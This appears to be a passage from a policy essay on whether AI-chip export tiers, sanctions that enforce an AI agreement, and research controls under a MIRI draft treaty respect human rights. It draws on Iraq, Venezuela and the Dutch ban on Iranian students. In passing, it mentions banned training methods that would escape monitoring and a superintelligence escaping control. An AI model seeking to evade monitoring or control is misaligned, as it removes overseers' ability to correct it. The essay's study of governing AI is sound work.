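A tier is a kind of forecast. Officials put a country in a lower tier because they expect that chips sent there are more likely to reach people who will misuse them. The difference in treatment is fair only as far as it tracks that danger, which suggests four tests:

- Conduct: the tier depends on what a government or company does, rather than on whose ally it is.
- Evidence: the regime publishes its reasons in enough detail for a country to answer them.
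- A way out: a country or company can move up by meeting published conditions that are within its power.
- Like cases: those who pose the same danger get the same treatment, including members of the club.

A country's tier should depend on the help it gives with enforcement, such as tracing missing shipments and sharing customs records. An ally may trace shipments faster and may already share records, but a non-ally can offer the same help. The Diffusion Rule's first condition, measures against diversion, meets this test. Its second does not, because a country could control its exports perfectly and still fail for having a different foreign policy.

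The November rule comes closer, since it cites a risk of diversion and threatens penalties for governments that tolerate evasion. But a country can have a smuggling problem even if its government is trying to stop it. In a letter to the Commerce Department, US senator Tom Cotton (2025) called Malaysia a high-risk transit point for smuggled chips but credited its officials with cracking down. He recommended helping them check who really owned new data centres, and testing technology to verify chips' locations. A year later, Malaysia became subject to a licence requirement. That may have been justified if large-scale smuggling had continued, but one would want to see the figures.

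The five countries need those figures to answer. In its summary of the rule, the Bureau calls their risk of diversion "higher-than-normal" without giving a number for any of them, and a few pages later it calls the risk "unacceptable". These are different claims, because a risk can be above normal and still quite small. According to Stan, US officials suspect one Singaporean company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips, but this is stronger evidence against the company than against Singapore. Governments often have good reasons to protect their sources, but publishing the number of suspected cases in each country, with a rough estimate of the chips involved, would seldom expose an informant.

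The Diffusion Rule offered somewhat better ways out of a lower tier than its successor does. A company in the middle tier could apply for approved status by meeting written security standards. A government's assurances could double its country's cap, although the country would go on a separate list, not into the top tier. Under the November rule, buyers can apply for individual licences, and anyone can comment until 19 January 2027. But the rule's summary describes the Commerce Secretary's power to add countries and lists no conditions for removing them. Countries can also negotiate, as Singapore and Malaysia are doing, but this favours those with something to offer. The adviser quoted by Gibson expects the hubs that settle with Washington fastest to attract most of the next round of projects.

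Both rules look weakest in how they treat like cases. The Diffusion Rule put only ten of the European Union's 27 members in its top tier, although goods move freely among all 27 and they share a law on sensitive exports. The split may have had a good reason, since national authorities enforce that law and some may do it better than others. But where the Bureau sets out the list, it gives its two conditions and the countries' names without showing why Spain met the conditions and Portugal did not.

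An American company and a Malaysian company could own identical data centres on the same street in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, using the same port and facing the same smugglers. Under the November rule, only the American company could receive chips without a licence. If the danger comes from the country, the exemption makes little sense, and if it comes from the company, it is unclear why the country is on the list. The Bureau can fairly reply that American courts can punish an American parent company whose chips go missing. That difference is real, but it concerns how easily the owner can be held to account. A Malaysian or Japanese company that accepted the same reporting and posted a large bond might be about as accountable, and a fair rule would give it the same exemption.

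These tests shouldn't be too strict. A regulator that finds chips leaking through ten countries can reasonably start with the worst five, as long as it gets to the others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's distinction between states fails most of the tests, yet few people think the world would be safer without the treaty. Failing the tests is a reason to reform a regime, but is seldom enough reason to deny its right to make rules.

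### Unfair, or below the floor

If Malaysia is on the list without good evidence, the rule wrongs Malaysians who lose contracts and jobs. This is seriously unfair, but nobody has a basic right to an industry that depends on another country's chips, and most of the workers Anwar is worried about could probably find other work. By Buchanan and Keohane's short list of basic rights, the rule would breach the floor only if it left people without the means to live and officials let this continue.

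The arms-embargo list comes closer to breaching the floor. It includes Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo, for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Under the Diffusion Rule, a hospital in Lisbon could have imported 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, while one in Port-au-Prince that wanted eight would have faced a presumption of denial. This difference in treatment fails all four tests, but it doesn't necessarily breach the floor, because the Haitian hospital could rent computing power abroad, and renting eight chips is far below the threshold in the November rule. A regime that knowingly blocked both imports and rentals while patients died would breach the floor.

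A regime that cuts off only some countries' hospitals falls below the human-rights floor because it cuts off hospitals, and the discrimination makes the wrong worse. Cutting off every country's hospitals would also breach the floor, and more people would die. Equal treatment alone is therefore no defence, and a poor country may gain very little by winning the same treatment as its neighbours.

A tier system that sorted people by descent should breach the floor even if nobody went hungry. In 2022 the UN's International Law Commission included the ban on racial discrimination and apartheid among the few rules from which no state may exempt itself. Buchanan and Keohane don't name this ban among the least controversial human rights, but it belongs there, since hardly any government openly defends racial discrimination.

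The American rules don't do this, because they go by where companies and their owners are based. But they require data centres and exporters to investigate whether anyone in China indirectly controls a customer. More than a fifth of Malaysians are of Chinese descent, and a nervous compliance officer might treat Chinese surnames as a warning sign. Officials could prevent much of this by stating that descent is not evidence of control, and by investigating complaints. If officials did nothing after learning that exporters were routinely turning away Malaysian citizens because of their names, they would share responsibility for the discrimination.

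The rule for nationality should be more limited, since almost every state treats citizens and foreigners differently in some ways, such as voting. Still, nationality should never decide whether someone keeps a basic right. Stopping a Chinese company in Germany from renting 10,000 chips might be justified or merely unfair, but stopping a German clinic from using supervised AI to diagnose its Chinese patients would breach the floor if their lives depended on it.

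## When do sanctions that enforce an AI agreement violate human rights?

Tiers and export licences apply even to countries that have broken no rule. When a government does break one, for example by starting a forbidden training run or turning inspectors away from a data centre, the usual response short of force is economic sanctions. These restrict trade, finance or travel to change the government's behaviour. In the draft by MIRI's researchers, they come after diplomacy and before sabotage. Some researchers think sanctions kill about as many people each year as war does, although they have a reputation for being humane because they involve no bombing.

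Comprehensive sanctions stop nearly all trade and finance with a country, as the UN's did with Iraq from 1990. Sectoral sanctions restrict one industry, as American sanctions did with Venezuelan oil from 2019. Targeted sanctions freeze the money of named people or companies, or stop them from travelling. An embargo on AI chips is sectoral. These labels describe what the law forbids, which can be a poor guide to who gets hurt. Oil brought in most of the export income and public revenue of Iraq, Iran and Venezuela, so sanctioning oil alone in those countries came close to sanctioning the whole economy.

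### How a trade ban reaches a hospital

Sanctions harm people most directly by reducing a country's income. When foreigners stop buying its main export, the government collects less money for clinics and clean water, and importers have fewer dollars for medicines and spare parts that the sanctions don't ban. North Korea may lawfully import food, but UN sanctions restrict its fuel and much of the industry its farms depend on, so people there grow and deliver less food, as Hazel Smith argues in a chapter introduced by Gordon (2025) in *Humanitarian Consequences*.

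Banks and suppliers often stop trade that the law allows. A bank risks an enormous fine if it handles a forbidden payment but earns little from a shipment of wheat, so it may refuse all business with the sanctioned country. Specialists call this overcompliance, and Esfandyar Batmanghelidj, another of Gordon's contributors, says it has made food scarcer for poor Iranians. AI companies would have the same incentive. If serving one forbidden customer could cost a cloud provider its chip licence, its safest course would be to close every account in the country, including those of hospitals.

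When sanctions cause a general shortage, the government under sanctions decides who goes without. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, in *General Comment No. 8* (1997), observed that sanctions can strengthen oppressive elites, who profit from running the black markets. A government that badly wants superintelligence will probably power its data centre before its clinics, so the shortage would hurt the project less than it hurt everyone else.

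In 2026 the United States restricted Cuba's oil imports, and severe fuel shortages and blackouts followed, according to UN News' *Cuba* (2026). The island's longer-term health problems are harder to attribute to sanctions. *Impact of economic sanctions on child health in Cuba* (Escobedo, de Armas and colleagues, 2026) reports that deaths of children under five rose from 6.0 to 8.3 per 1,000 births over a decade. But the United States has had sanctions on Cuba since 1962, so something must have changed during that decade, whether tighter enforcement, the Cuban government's policies or both.

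### Iraq's missing half million

The sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s are the closest precedent for sanctioning a state that resists arms inspectors. The Security Council imposed them after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and after the 1991 war it made lifting them conditional on Iraq destroying its weapons of mass destruction. Before the sanctions, Iraq imported about 70% of its food.

Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, trace the two estimates that most shaped opinion abroad. In 1995 researchers for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization surveyed families in Baghdad, using field staff from Saddam Hussein's government, and suggested that sanctions had killed 567,000 children. When interviewers went back to the same women in 1996 and 1997, they could not confirm many of the deaths. In 1999 Unicef surveyed a much larger sample, about 24,000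 households in the part of Iraq that Saddam controlled, again using interviewers supplied by the government. The results showed the death rate among under-fives rising from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. Unicef's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if the progress of the 1980s had continued.

Three large surveys conducted after the 2003 invasion contradict this, all putting child mortality in 1995–2000 at around 40 per 1,000, with only a slight rise around 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the Iraqi government rigged the 1999 survey to get the sanctions lifted, either by pressuring the interviewers or by altering the data afterwards. Estimates of excess deaths made before the invasion varied widely. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* cites estimates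 of 380,000 to 480,000 for 1991–98 and of no more than 68,000 for 1991–96.

The later surveys do not show that the sanctions were harmless. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* reports a health ministry estimate that Iraq's health funding fell by 90% during the 1990s. Members of the Security Council held up contracts for medical goods that Iraq was entitled to import. The sanctions could also have caused many deaths even though the death rate barely changed for a decade, if it would otherwise have fallen. Dyson and Cetorelli still consider the sanctions a very small part of the harm Saddam's rule did to the country, and think food rationing and sanctions-busting reduced their effects.

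An AI regime could face the same problem with evidence. The sanctioned government has a motive to invent deaths, and the governments imposing the sanctions have a motive to dismiss real deaths as propaganda. A state that won't let inspectors into a data centre may also refuse to let independent surveyors count deaths, so the regime would need other sources, such as drug companies' delivery records.

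### Deaths in 152 countries

Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025), in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, tried to measure the average effect of sanctions on death rates. They matched death rates for seven age groups in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021 with a database of American, European and UN sanctions. The effect is hard to isolate because governments tend to come under sanctions when things are already going badly, for instance during a war or after a coup, so deaths might have risen anyway.

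The study used several methods to separate the effect of sanctions from other causes of death. It compared each country with itself before and after sanctions, adjusting for worldwide trends and for differences in income, schooling, democracy and war. It also gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that most resembled the sanctioned ones. Deaths did not rise significantly before sanctions began. Afterwards, infant mortality rose by about 6% in the first three years, 9% in the next three and more than 10% after that. Finally, the study used countries' votes in the UN General Assembly to estimate the effect. Countries that vote very differently from the United States are more likely to face American sanctions, and there is no other obvious way for those votes to affect infant mortality.

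They estimate that sanctions raise the death rate of children under five by nearly 9% and that of people aged 60 to 80 by about 2%. They calculate that unilateral sanctions, meaning American or European ones without a parallel UN regime, caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95% confidence interval 367,838 to 760,677). Fighting killed about 106,000 people a year in the same period, and some estimates put all war deaths, including civilians, at around half a million a year.

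The estimate of 564,258 deaths a year is less certain than the finding that sanctions increase deaths. The main indicator records only whether a type of sanction was in place, so it treats a crushing embargo and a mild restriction of the same type alike. The estimate equals 3.6% of all deaths in the sanctioned countries, which implies that about 16 million people a year died there, more than a quarter of the world's deaths. The group must include some very populous countries, and the calculation applies the same average increase to each of them. The votes may not isolate the effect of sanctions either, because a government that quarrels with Washington may also manage its economy badly. Rodríguez and colleagues got similar results in most versions of their analysis after allowing for trade and economic policy, but they cannot rule this out.

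Individual countries don't always fit the average. Majdzadeh (2026), in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, points out that Iran has been under some of the world's longest and heaviest sanctions without any clear break in its life expectancy. He still sees harm, which appeared earlier in medicine shortages, higher costs and interrupted treatment. He would monitor those problems directly, because life expectancy changes too late to serve as a warning.

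Researchers disagree more sharply about how much sanctions harmed Venezuela, which more than eight million people have left since its collapse began in 2013. Morales-Arilla, Santos and Partipilo Cornielles (2026), in *Identifying Economic and Migration Effects of US Sanctions*, reason that if sanctions caused the collapse by damaging the oil industry, oil-producing districts should have suffered most, and they find no sign that they did. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because oil money went to the central government, whose budget cuts hurt people everywhere. The same researchers had argued that the economy did better under sanctions than its earlier trend predicted. Rodríguez (2026), in *On the implausibility of the benign sanctions hypothesis*, replied that the trend they projected implied a 98% fall in output, which would have left Venezuelans with $107 a head, less than half the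 income of Burundi. The reply is convincing on that point, but output had fallen by 17% in 2016 alone, before the main sanctions, so the government had plainly done great damage by itself.

Rodríguez has been an expert witness in litigation involving Venezuela, and the think tank that paid for the mortality research, the Center for Economic and Policy Research, employs critics of American sanctions. Weisbrot and Jeffrey Sachs had earlier attributed 40,000 Venezuelan deaths to sanctions, using a method that Brookings researchers judged unfit for the purpose in *Revisiting the evidence*. Rodríguez counts 53 peer-reviewed studies of living conditions published before this dispute, and 52 of them found harm. That agreement proves less if the studies are weak, and of the 31 core studies that reviewers selected for *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems*, only one came close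 to an experimental design. It seems safe to say that sanctions that cut a poor country's income kill children. The evidence is too weak to support an exact number, but even a tenth of the main estimate would be 56,000 deaths a year.

### What sanctioning states owe the population

According to the Committee's 1997 comment, people do not forfeit their basic rights because their leaders have broken international law. The government under sanctions keeps all its duties to them, including the duty to negotiate with other states to reduce the damage. The states that impose the sanctions must take the population's rights into account when they design the measures, monitor the effects for as long as the measures last, and respond to any disproportionate suffering among vulnerable groups. The Committee adds that an outside power that takes even partial responsibility for conditions in a country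 must do everything it can to protect the people there. These duties go beyond Buchanan and Keohane's floor, but the comment, like the Committee's comment on science, is not binding.

The usual safeguard is a humanitarian exemption. The Committee found the exemptions of the 1990s far too narrow, since they didn't cover repairs to water systems or access to primary schools. Aid agencies also struggled to get approval for exempt supplies. In December 2022 the Security Council partly fixed this with Resolution 2664. It lets UN agencies, the Red Cross and many aid groups make payments and deliver goods for humanitarian purposes without breaching the Council's asset freezes, so they don't have to ask permission each time.

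That resolution would do little for patients in a country sanctioned under an AI agreement. It covers asset freezes but not bans on particular goods, and it protects aid organisations, although most countries buy most of their food and medicine commercially. It also doesn't govern sanctions that states impose on their own, so a council of two governments would have to write its own exemption. To protect hospitals, that exemption would need to cover commercial sellers and their banks, as well as the computing that medical care relies on.

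The UN also has a monitor for sanctions imposed without the Security Council's authority, the Human Rights Council's special rapporteur on unilateral coercive measures. Alena Douhan, who held the post until 2026, worked on ways to monitor the effects of sanctions and overcompliance in *Monitoring and assessment of the impact of unilateral sanctions and overcompliance* (2024). A year later she reported that unilateral sanctions harm all economic, labour and social rights, according to Raja (2025), in *UN*. Her successor, Zaina Jallad, addressed the Council in September, according to the United Nations' *63rd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026). The Council's advisory committee has also been preparing a study of how such measures affect access to health care, and it invited evidence in the International Sociological Association's *UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee call for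 inputs* (2026).

The MIRI draft would put China in an awkward position, because under it China and the United States could organise the kind of sanctions that China has condemned at the UN. On 1 October China's ambassador to the UN, speaking for 28 countries that included Russia and Iran, said that unilateral coercive measures severely violate the right to life and demanded an immediate end to them, according to Xinhua's *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at UN* (2026). Going through the Security Council would answer that complaint but would not necessarily protect people's health. Rodríguez and colleagues found no significant effect of UN sanctions on deaths, but they warn that their data can't rule out a substantial one. An earlier study by Gutmann and colleagues linked UN sanctions to a loss of 1.2 to 1.4 years of life expectancy.

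### Names on a list

Freezing a suspected chip smuggler's bank account may punish the wrong person, though it doesn't threaten anyone else's food supply. In October 2001 a Security Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected backer of al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. Nobody told him what the evidence was. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the freeze as it applied to him, holding that EU courts must protect fundamental rights even when the EU carries out a Security Council decision. The EU sent him a summary of the reasons and listed him again. In 2013 the court upheld a ruling in his favour and said judges must be able to check that at least one of the reasons given has a solid factual basis, using secret evidence if necessary.

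Meanwhile the Security Council had created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests to come off the al-Qaeda list. Since 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the name comes off after 60 days unless all fifteen members of the sanctions committee agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012. People on most other UN lists have no comparable reviewer.

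An AI regime could copy this arrangement for the brokers, engineers and data-centre owners it blacklists. But the safeguard depends on how hard it is to get fifteen governments to agree. On a council of two, the governments that listed someone could overrule the reviewer by agreeing with each other. The reviewer's decision would therefore have to be final, or subject to appeal only to a court.

National sanctions lists need independent review too. In May 2026 a US judge ruled that American sanctions on Francesca Albanese, a UN expert on the Palestinian territories, violated her right to free expression, and the government took her off its list. Two weeks after the ruling it put her back, because an appeals court had suspended the judgment (Firmin, 2026, *Trump Administration Weaponises Sanctions Against Human Rights*). Albanese could at least challenge her listing in court, but the MIRI draft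 itself provides no court where a broker blacklisted by its council could do the same.

Listing a company can also harm many people outside it. If a regime froze the assets of a national power company because it supplied a forbidden data centre, it would cut off power to everyone on the grid.

### Means, blame and consent

Officials who impose sanctions usually say they don't intend to hurt civilians. Many moral theories treat intended harm as worse than harm that is only foreseen, provided the foreseen harm isn't a means to the goal and isn't out of proportion to the good done. So it matters how the sanctions are supposed to work. An embargo that keeps chips out of a data centre doesn't depend on harming civilians, but one meant to make people miserable enough to turn on their rulers does. Joy Gordon's 1999 essay *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* objects that sanctions of the second kind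 use innocent people's suffering as a tool of persuasion. Rodríguez and colleagues say that American policymakers have in some cases acknowledged worsening living conditions as part of the plan.

A planner could argue that the sanctions are meant to cut government revenue, not to make the population go hungry. That distinction is fair at the start, but it weakens once hospital figures show that civilians are being harmed, because an institution can knowingly continue a harm that it foresaw but did not intend.

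States that impose sanctions can still share the blame for the harm even if, as the planner might reply, the government could end the sanctions tomorrow by opening the data centre. The government is also to blame, and sometimes carries most of the responsibility. If food and medicine can get in and officials steal them, the nonproliferation regime has not starved anyone. But armies that besieged towns could also say that the prince was free to surrender, and people inside the walls died because of what both sides did. Patients have even less control over the outcome, since a government willing to defy the United States and China together is unlikely to back down because clinics are short of insulin.

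Sanctions are easier to justify if the people they hurt consent to them, as happened to some extent in South Africa. The African National Congress and Archbishop Desmond Tutu called for sanctions against the apartheid government even though black workers would lose jobs, so outsiders could reasonably claim to be acting with the victims. No popular movement is likely to ask for sanctions over limits on AI computing, and in a dictatorship nobody could check whether people agreed. Defenders can still argue that sanctions serve these people's interests, because they would die with everyone else if a superintelligence escaped control. But that doesn't justify the hardship if a narrower measure would stop the project equally well. Babies, who would bear much of the risk from sanctions, also can't consent.

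Sanctions are sometimes the alternative to war, and a government that skips them and sends bombers has probably done worse. But sanctions should be compared with the war or raid that would really happen, and a brief strike on one building could kill far fewer people than ten years of poverty under sanctions. Sanctions also do not reliably prevent wars. Iraq was under them for more than twelve years and was then invaded. In 2010, Tony Blair was still defending the invasion with child-mortality figures that Saddam's government had faked.

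### A government that turns inspectors away

Suppose the government of a middle-income country of 30 million people, where 210,000 people die in an ordinary year, refuses to let inspectors into a large data centre. Other states could respond with a chip embargo, in which all states would stop selling the country AI chips and chipmaking machines and stop renting it large amounts of computing power. They could also impose a general embargo on its trade and banking, with exemptions for food and medicine.

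The chip embargo cuts the project off from what it most needs. It also reduces jobs and growth in the country, and the country's scientists would resent it. But people can live without AI chips, so the embargo stays above the subsistence line as long as the regime allows small orders for hospitals and leaves remote medical services running. Without those exceptions it could fall below that line, for the same reasons that it is wrong to cut off a health ministry's X-ray readings.

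The general embargo would very likely fall below the line. If it raised deaths by as much as the average in Rodríguez and colleagues' estimate, it would cause about 7,500 of those 210,000 deaths, with a plausible range of roughly 5,000 to 10,000. A total embargo could well be worse than the average sanction. The exemptions would help less than they seem to, since a hospital can't buy exempt insulin if the country has no foreign currency and no bank will take its payment. The regime's officials could read these studies before signing the order, so the deaths would be foreseeable, and if they kept the embargo after the deaths began, the violation would be persistent.

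A government that has already stockpiled chips can go on training for years without buying more. This is one good argument for a wider embargo, but a wider embargo doesn't remove the chips either. It can only persuade the government to give them up, and this often fails. Felbermayr and colleagues counted about 35% of sanctions between 2000 and 2016 as successes or partial successes, and North Korea has gone on building nuclear weapons under UN sanctions since 2006. A dangerous training run may also take months, while deaths from sanctions grow over years, so most of the harm could come after the chance to prevent the danger has passed. If the chip embargo fails, and the threat is as urgent as MIRI's researchers think, the members will soon have to decide whether to use force, with or without a wider embargo.

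Some measures fall between the two. Freezing the assets of the company that runs the data centre, and refusing to buy its services, would put pressure on the people responsible at little risk to anyone's food. Data centres use a lot of electricity, but cutting off fuel or generators could still hurt civilians because the government would choose where the blackouts fell. A ban on buying the country's chips would be harmless in most places but severe in South Korea, which earns a fifth or more of its export income from semiconductors. The target's wealth and food supply also matter. Russia has been under very wide sanctions since 2022 without going hungry, partly because it grows its own grain and can still sell its oil. A Gulf state is rich but imports most of its food, so it could withstand a financial embargo much more easily than an interruption to shipping.

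A government under any sanction needs to know how to get it lifted. After the 2003 invasion, American-led investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons stocks in 1991, so Iraqis had lived under sanctions for about twelve years over weapons that no longer existed. Saddam's government was largely to blame, since it had obstructed the inspectors and lied to them. But nobody could prove that the weapons were gone, and this would be even harder with AI, because no inspector could show that a country of 30 million people has no hidden cluster of a few dozen chips. The conditions for lifting sanctions should therefore be actions a government can take, such as opening named buildings and handing over its purchase records.

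## May a regime restrict scientists to stop knowledge from spreading?

A chip embargo doesn't stop knowledge from spreading. Someone who works out how to train a model with a tenth of the computing power can explain the method in an email. To prevent this, governments have to restrict the people who have the knowledge. They have long done this to scientists, with measures ranging from reviewing their papers before publication to killing them.

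### From review to assassination

| Measure | A documented case | Right most directly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | In 2012 the Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier get an export licence before he published work on bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets | Freedom of research and expression |
| Secrecy by default | In 1979 an American judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works | Freedom of expression |
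| Licences for telling foreigners | In 2014 the Californian equipment maker Intevac agreed to pay $115,000 after letting a Russian employee see controlled technology without a licence | Equal treatment at work |
| Study and visa bans | From 2008 the Netherlands kept Iranians out of certain courses | Education and equal treatment |
| Travel limits | In 1934 the Soviet Union stopped the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa from returning to his laboratory in Cambridge | Leaving one's country |
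| Tracking jobs | From 1994 an international centre in Moscow paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, partly to know where they were | Privacy and choice of work |
| Compulsory interviews | In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to question Iraqi scientists in private | Silence, and safety from one's own government |
| Prosecution | In 2009 an American court sentenced J. Reece Roth, a retired professor, to four years in prison for sharing military drone research with Chinese and Iranian students | Liberty and a fair trial |
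| Killing | In 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, on a road near Tehran | Life |

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, as Scher and colleagues explain, information about making atomic weapons is restricted from the moment it exists unless officials release it, a doctrine known as "born secret". A physicist can therefore break the law by publishing an idea she worked out alone, without seeing any government document. The US Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine violates free speech, because the government dropped the *Progressive* case after others printed similar details.

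American law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". An employer may need a licence before a Russian engineer can see designs that an American colleague can see without one. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt, so the rule doesn't depend on birthplace, but it still burdens people because of their citizenship rather than their conduct.

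AI researchers already face limits like these. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and *The Information* reported that some employees of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. Since October 2022 Americans have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, so some left their jobs there. In 2020 a presidential order barred Chinese graduate students and researchers whom the US government linked to China's military from entering the United States. A Chinese doctoral student in machine learning could therefore have trouble both leaving China and entering the United States.

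The UN committee that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has said that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. China has signed that covenant but not ratified it. States that ratified the companion covenant on economic, social and cultural rights have agreed to respect the freedom that scientific research needs, a duty separate from the right to share in the benefits of science. Both covenants allow restrictions, and neither gives scientists an unlimited right to publish.

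Most of these measures don't breach the human-rights floor. A scientist whom a regime bars from one line of research suffers a serious loss, perhaps of the work she spent twenty years learning to do. But if she can still earn a living and choose other work, she keeps the basic liberties on Buchanan and Keohane's short list. A regime breaches the floor if it jails her without a fair trial, forces her into a job or kills her.

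### What the MIRI draft asks of researchers

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of work: methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training methods that would escape monitoring, better methods of making AI chips, and better chip designs. A Research Controls division of the regime's technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments would monitor, and "banned" research, which they would have to prevent. Members could not share banned research, including by teaching or publishing it. The draft doesn't specify whether a lecture on a widely known technique would count as sharing.

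Under Article IX, each member would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. The United States and China would interview people who used to do restricted research or work close to it, and the interviewee's home state might supervise. The regime could track where these people work, and the two governments could place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues say penalties may need to be severe. In a footnote, they suggest that members might extend the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately seek superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth".

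The number of people affected depends on where the regime draws the line. Scher and colleagues think that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier AI. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, based on the 2,708 contributors named for six well-known models and an allowance for companies that publish no such lists. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The main chip companies employ around a million people, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Interviewing 5,000 people is feasible, but the draft also covers chip research and "areas adjacent" to anything restricted, so it would probably affect many more people, even if the regime monitored chip companies instead of each employee.

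In the June 2026 paper on verifying research bans, Scher lists 28 mechanisms. Some are mild, such as rewards for whistleblowers or sworn statements from several employees of a company that no banned research is under way. Others would intrude on researchers much more, such as sting operations, lie detectors, monitoring software on work computers and secure offices without personal phones. Scher expects that a criminal ban would cut effort on the banned research to 1–10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. He also warns that governments could misuse these tools for political repression.

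Lie detectors show why screening everybody is a bad way to find a few offenders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 50,000 researchers are doing banned work, and that a test catches 80% of the guilty and wrongly flags 10% of the innocent. It would flag 40 guilty people and 4,995 innocent ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be guilty. Scher concedes that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable for screening, but thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. That might be harmless if the investigation were discreet and fair, but it might be disastrous in a country where suspicion is enough to end a career.

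A Chinese researcher interviewed by American officials can't speak freely with a Chinese official in the room, but if the official leaves, her own government may suspect her of treason. In Iraq before the 2003 invasion, many scientists refused to meet inspectors without a witness or a tape recorder. The MIRI draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would help, but it does not say whether a researcher may decline an interview.

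### The Dutch ban on Iranian students

The best-documented attempt to stop knowledge from spreading by restricting people of one nationality began in December 2006, when the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1737. The Council called on states to prevent "specialized teaching or training of Iranian nationals" in subjects that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear activities or its means of delivering nuclear weapons. In 2008 the Netherlands responded by banning the teaching of such subjects to Iranians without the education minister's permission. It also closed certain nuclear sites to them, including the Borssele power station and the research reactors in Delft and Petten. According to a television report cited in DutchNews' *Iranian students face discrimination* (2010), no other country had banned Iranians from these subjects. DutchNews' *Ban on Iranian students is discriminatory,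 says supreme court* (2012) reports that the University of Twente refused all students from Iran for a time, saying it could not keep them away from open lectures.

A student, a doctoral candidate and a professor, all Dutch-Iranian dual nationals, sued the Dutch state. The professor was Nasser Kalantar, a nuclear physicist who had worked at the University of Groningen since 1993. According to UKrant's *Kalantar is waiting for the apology*, he and some of his doctoral students were no longer welcome at meetings at sites such as Petten. In Expatica's *Iranian students take Dutch state to court*, Behnam Taebi, a spokesman for the Iranian students, said they objected to the Dutch interpretation of the resolution rather than to the resolution itself.

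In February 2010 a court in The Hague agreed that the rule was discriminatory. The government appealed, but softened the rule in the meantime. Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Sanctieregeling Iran 2007* (2010), the official text in the government gazette, dropped the ban on entering nuclear sites, because visiting a building is not the same as receiving specialised training. Bachelor's students remained exempt. The minister would now refuse permission only if an applicant posed an unacceptably large risk of helping Iran's programme, and anyone refused could appeal. The government said this made clear that it was not targeting Iranians as a group, although only Iranians had to ask for permission.

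In April 2011, the appeal court upheld the first ruling. According to the claimants' press release on berthub.eu, the judges found that the stigma hurt all three claimants' chances of academic work or doctoral research. They also thought the exclusion was ineffective, and that a state wanting to protect its secrets better should take precautions against everybody. The foreign minister then told parliament, in Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2011), that the ruling applied only to the three claimants and that the state would keep applying the rule to other Iranians.

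The Supreme Court rejected the state's final appeal on 14 December 2012. The government had argued that the resolution itself singled out Iranians, so the Netherlands had no choice. According to the court's annual report, Hoge Raad's *Verslag over 2012*, the judges considered how much freedom the state had in carrying out the resolution, and whether it had done everything it could to reconcile the resolution with its duty not to discriminate by nationality. They found that the resolution could be read as not requiring a distinction by nationality. Other countries had carried it out without one, and the judges found the state's reasons for not doing the same unconvincing.

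The court's reasoning is narrower than the result suggests. It held that a state must look for a way to honour both the Security Council's resolution and human rights before it discriminates. It did not hold that nationality may never count, or that human rights always override the Security Council. A resolution that could not be reconciled with human rights would have been a harder case, because obligations under the UN Charter take priority over those under other treaties. Busstra (2014), in *The Thin Line Between Deference and Indifference*, criticises the judges for following European rulings such as Kadi too easily, without developing their own reasoning. Busstra advised the foreign ministry, which had written the rule, but the criticism is fair. It makes the wording of any AI agreement important, because courts may be unable to protect people whose nationality the text names.

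By May 2013 the ban had led to only 13 requests for permission. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Jasper van Dijk (SP) en Van Meenen (D66)* (2013) records the education minister's answer that four of the students had needed no permission, two had received it and seven had not. She saw no reason to apologise and ruled out compensation. The rule marked every Iranian scientist in the country as a possible spy but formally stopped seven people, though others may never have applied because they expected a refusal.

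The government rewrote the rule that autumn. Under Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Sanctieregeling Iran 2012* (2013), students and researchers of every nationality, including the Dutch, needed permission, but the list of subjects shrank to six highly specialised ones at Delft's technical university, among them reactor physics and the re-entry of spacecraft. This seems a much better rule, because it put a small burden on more people but no longer insulted one group.

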